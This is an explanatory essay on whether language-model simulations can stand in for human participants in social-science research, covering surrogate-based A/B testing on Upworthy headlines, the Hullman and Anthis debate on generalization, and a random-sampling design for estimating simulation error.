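Researchers may want to know the effect of a change that no person has yet seen. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) adapts a method from medicine, where a trial may measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. The model's prediction, s, substitutes for human behaviour. Researchers use earlier experiments on people to estimate μ(x, s), the average human outcome among cases with characteristics x and prediction s. They then run the new experiment on the model,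 use μ to convert each prediction into an expected human outcome, and compare the averages of the two conditions.

The model does not have to match people's behaviour. If its predicted click rates are always half the real ones, μ doubles them. The method instead needs two assumptions:

- **Surrogacy.** Once x and s are known, knowing which version someone saw gives no further information about what they will do. This fails if a headline attracts clicks with a pun that has no effect on the model's prediction. Both headlines then get the same s, and the estimated effect is zero however people react.
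- **Comparability.** The relationship μ, learned from earlier experiments, is the same in the new one.

Random variation between the model's replies also shrinks the estimated effect. If this noise has the same variance as the useful part of the prediction and μ is linear, using one reply per case recovers half of the true effect, and averaging ten replies per case recovers 91%.

Persson and colleagues tried the method on 417 experiments in which the website Upworthy compared a headline phrased as a question with one that was not. Questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's uncorrected predictions gave a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect. The two most flexible ways of estimating μ gave drops of 0.072 and 0.079 points, which are still only 62% and 68% of the human effect. Persson and colleagues conclude that these estimates close the gap, because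 the remaining difference is not statistically significant. They fitted μ to other Upworthy headline tests, including tests of question headlines, so this was not a test on a new kind of treatment.

A researcher can check surrogacy on past experiments by comparing the average converted prediction with the average human outcome in each condition. A mismatch is evidence against surrogacy, but even if the averages match, the assumption may not hold for a new treatment that affects people in a way no earlier one did. Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation is most promising.

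### Can agreement in one setting justify substitution in another?

Many studies use none of these statistical corrections. They show that a model agrees with people in one setting, then suggest using it without people in a related one. Hullman and colleagues argue that this approach cannot support research meant to confirm a hypothesis. They say a model's answers can replace human ones only if the model has not trained on the scenarios being studied and its errors do not change the averages that define the quantity of interest.

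High accuracy does not guarantee this. If a model overestimates donations by one party's supporters by $5 and underestimates those of the other party's supporters by $5, its average error can be zero while the gap between the parties is off by $10. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Ruling out such errors in a new setting requires human data from that setting, which the model's responses were meant to replace.

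Jessica Hullman raised the problem in a 2025 blog post: "how do you expect to accurately simulate conditional distributions you've never observed?" She expects models to be better at filling in missing survey answers than at predicting behaviour in new scenarios.

Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic. They list five obstacles and consider all of them tractable: too little diversity, inaccuracy about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, humanlike results from unhumanlike mechanisms, and poor generalization to new contexts. They recommend prompts with richer context and fine-tuning on social science data. They think researchers can already use simulations cautiously in pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities may matter more than avoiding false positives.

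The two positions overlap. Hullman and colleagues also see a role for simulations in exploratory work, and Anthis and colleagues think simulations must generalize reliably before they can be widely used. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of the problem better models and methods will solve.

The fine-tuning results from BehaviorBench support the view that diversity is tractable. There is much less evidence on generalization. According to Hullman and colleagues, only one of the 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed compared models with people on new scenarios. That study, which covered 70 experiments on representative US samples, was encouraging. Anthis and colleagues report that GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. However, it overestimated the size of the effects.

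Two other successes that Anthis and colleagues cite are weaker evidence for substitution. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur is better at predicting human choices than at generating them, and the simulations built from long interviews predicted only the answers of the people interviewed.

Even in exploratory work, the value of simulations depends on how researchers read the results. In a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people. If one model had both rates, its significant results would be useless for picking out promising ideas, because they would be about as common for ideas that failed among people as for those that succeeded. Some of those failures may have been real effects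 that the original studies were too small to detect, but this is still a strong reason to rank ideas by predicted effect and ignore significance. Rankings can also be wrong, especially for small effects, which are common in social science. In another set of simulations, the model got the direction of 2 out of 12 effects wrong, and both were among the smaller ones.

A better model would make smaller errors, but researchers would still not know how large they were in a setting without human data. Hullman and colleagues describe a study design that estimates the average error across many settings by collecting human data in a random sample of them. Suppose a researcher lists 1,000 possible auctions that differ in the number of bidders, the reserve price and the payment rule, and runs 50 of them, chosen at random, with real people. If the researcher did not use those 50 to choose the model or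 the prompt, the average error on them is a fair estimate of the average error on the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the auctions.

Agreement in some settings can therefore justify a claim about others on the list if the tested settings were chosen at random. The claim applies to the average over the list, not to any particular auction on it, and doesn't extend to settings outside the list. For example, if the human bidders' values ranged from $0 to $50, the test doesn't estimate how far the model's bids would be from people's for an item worth $500.
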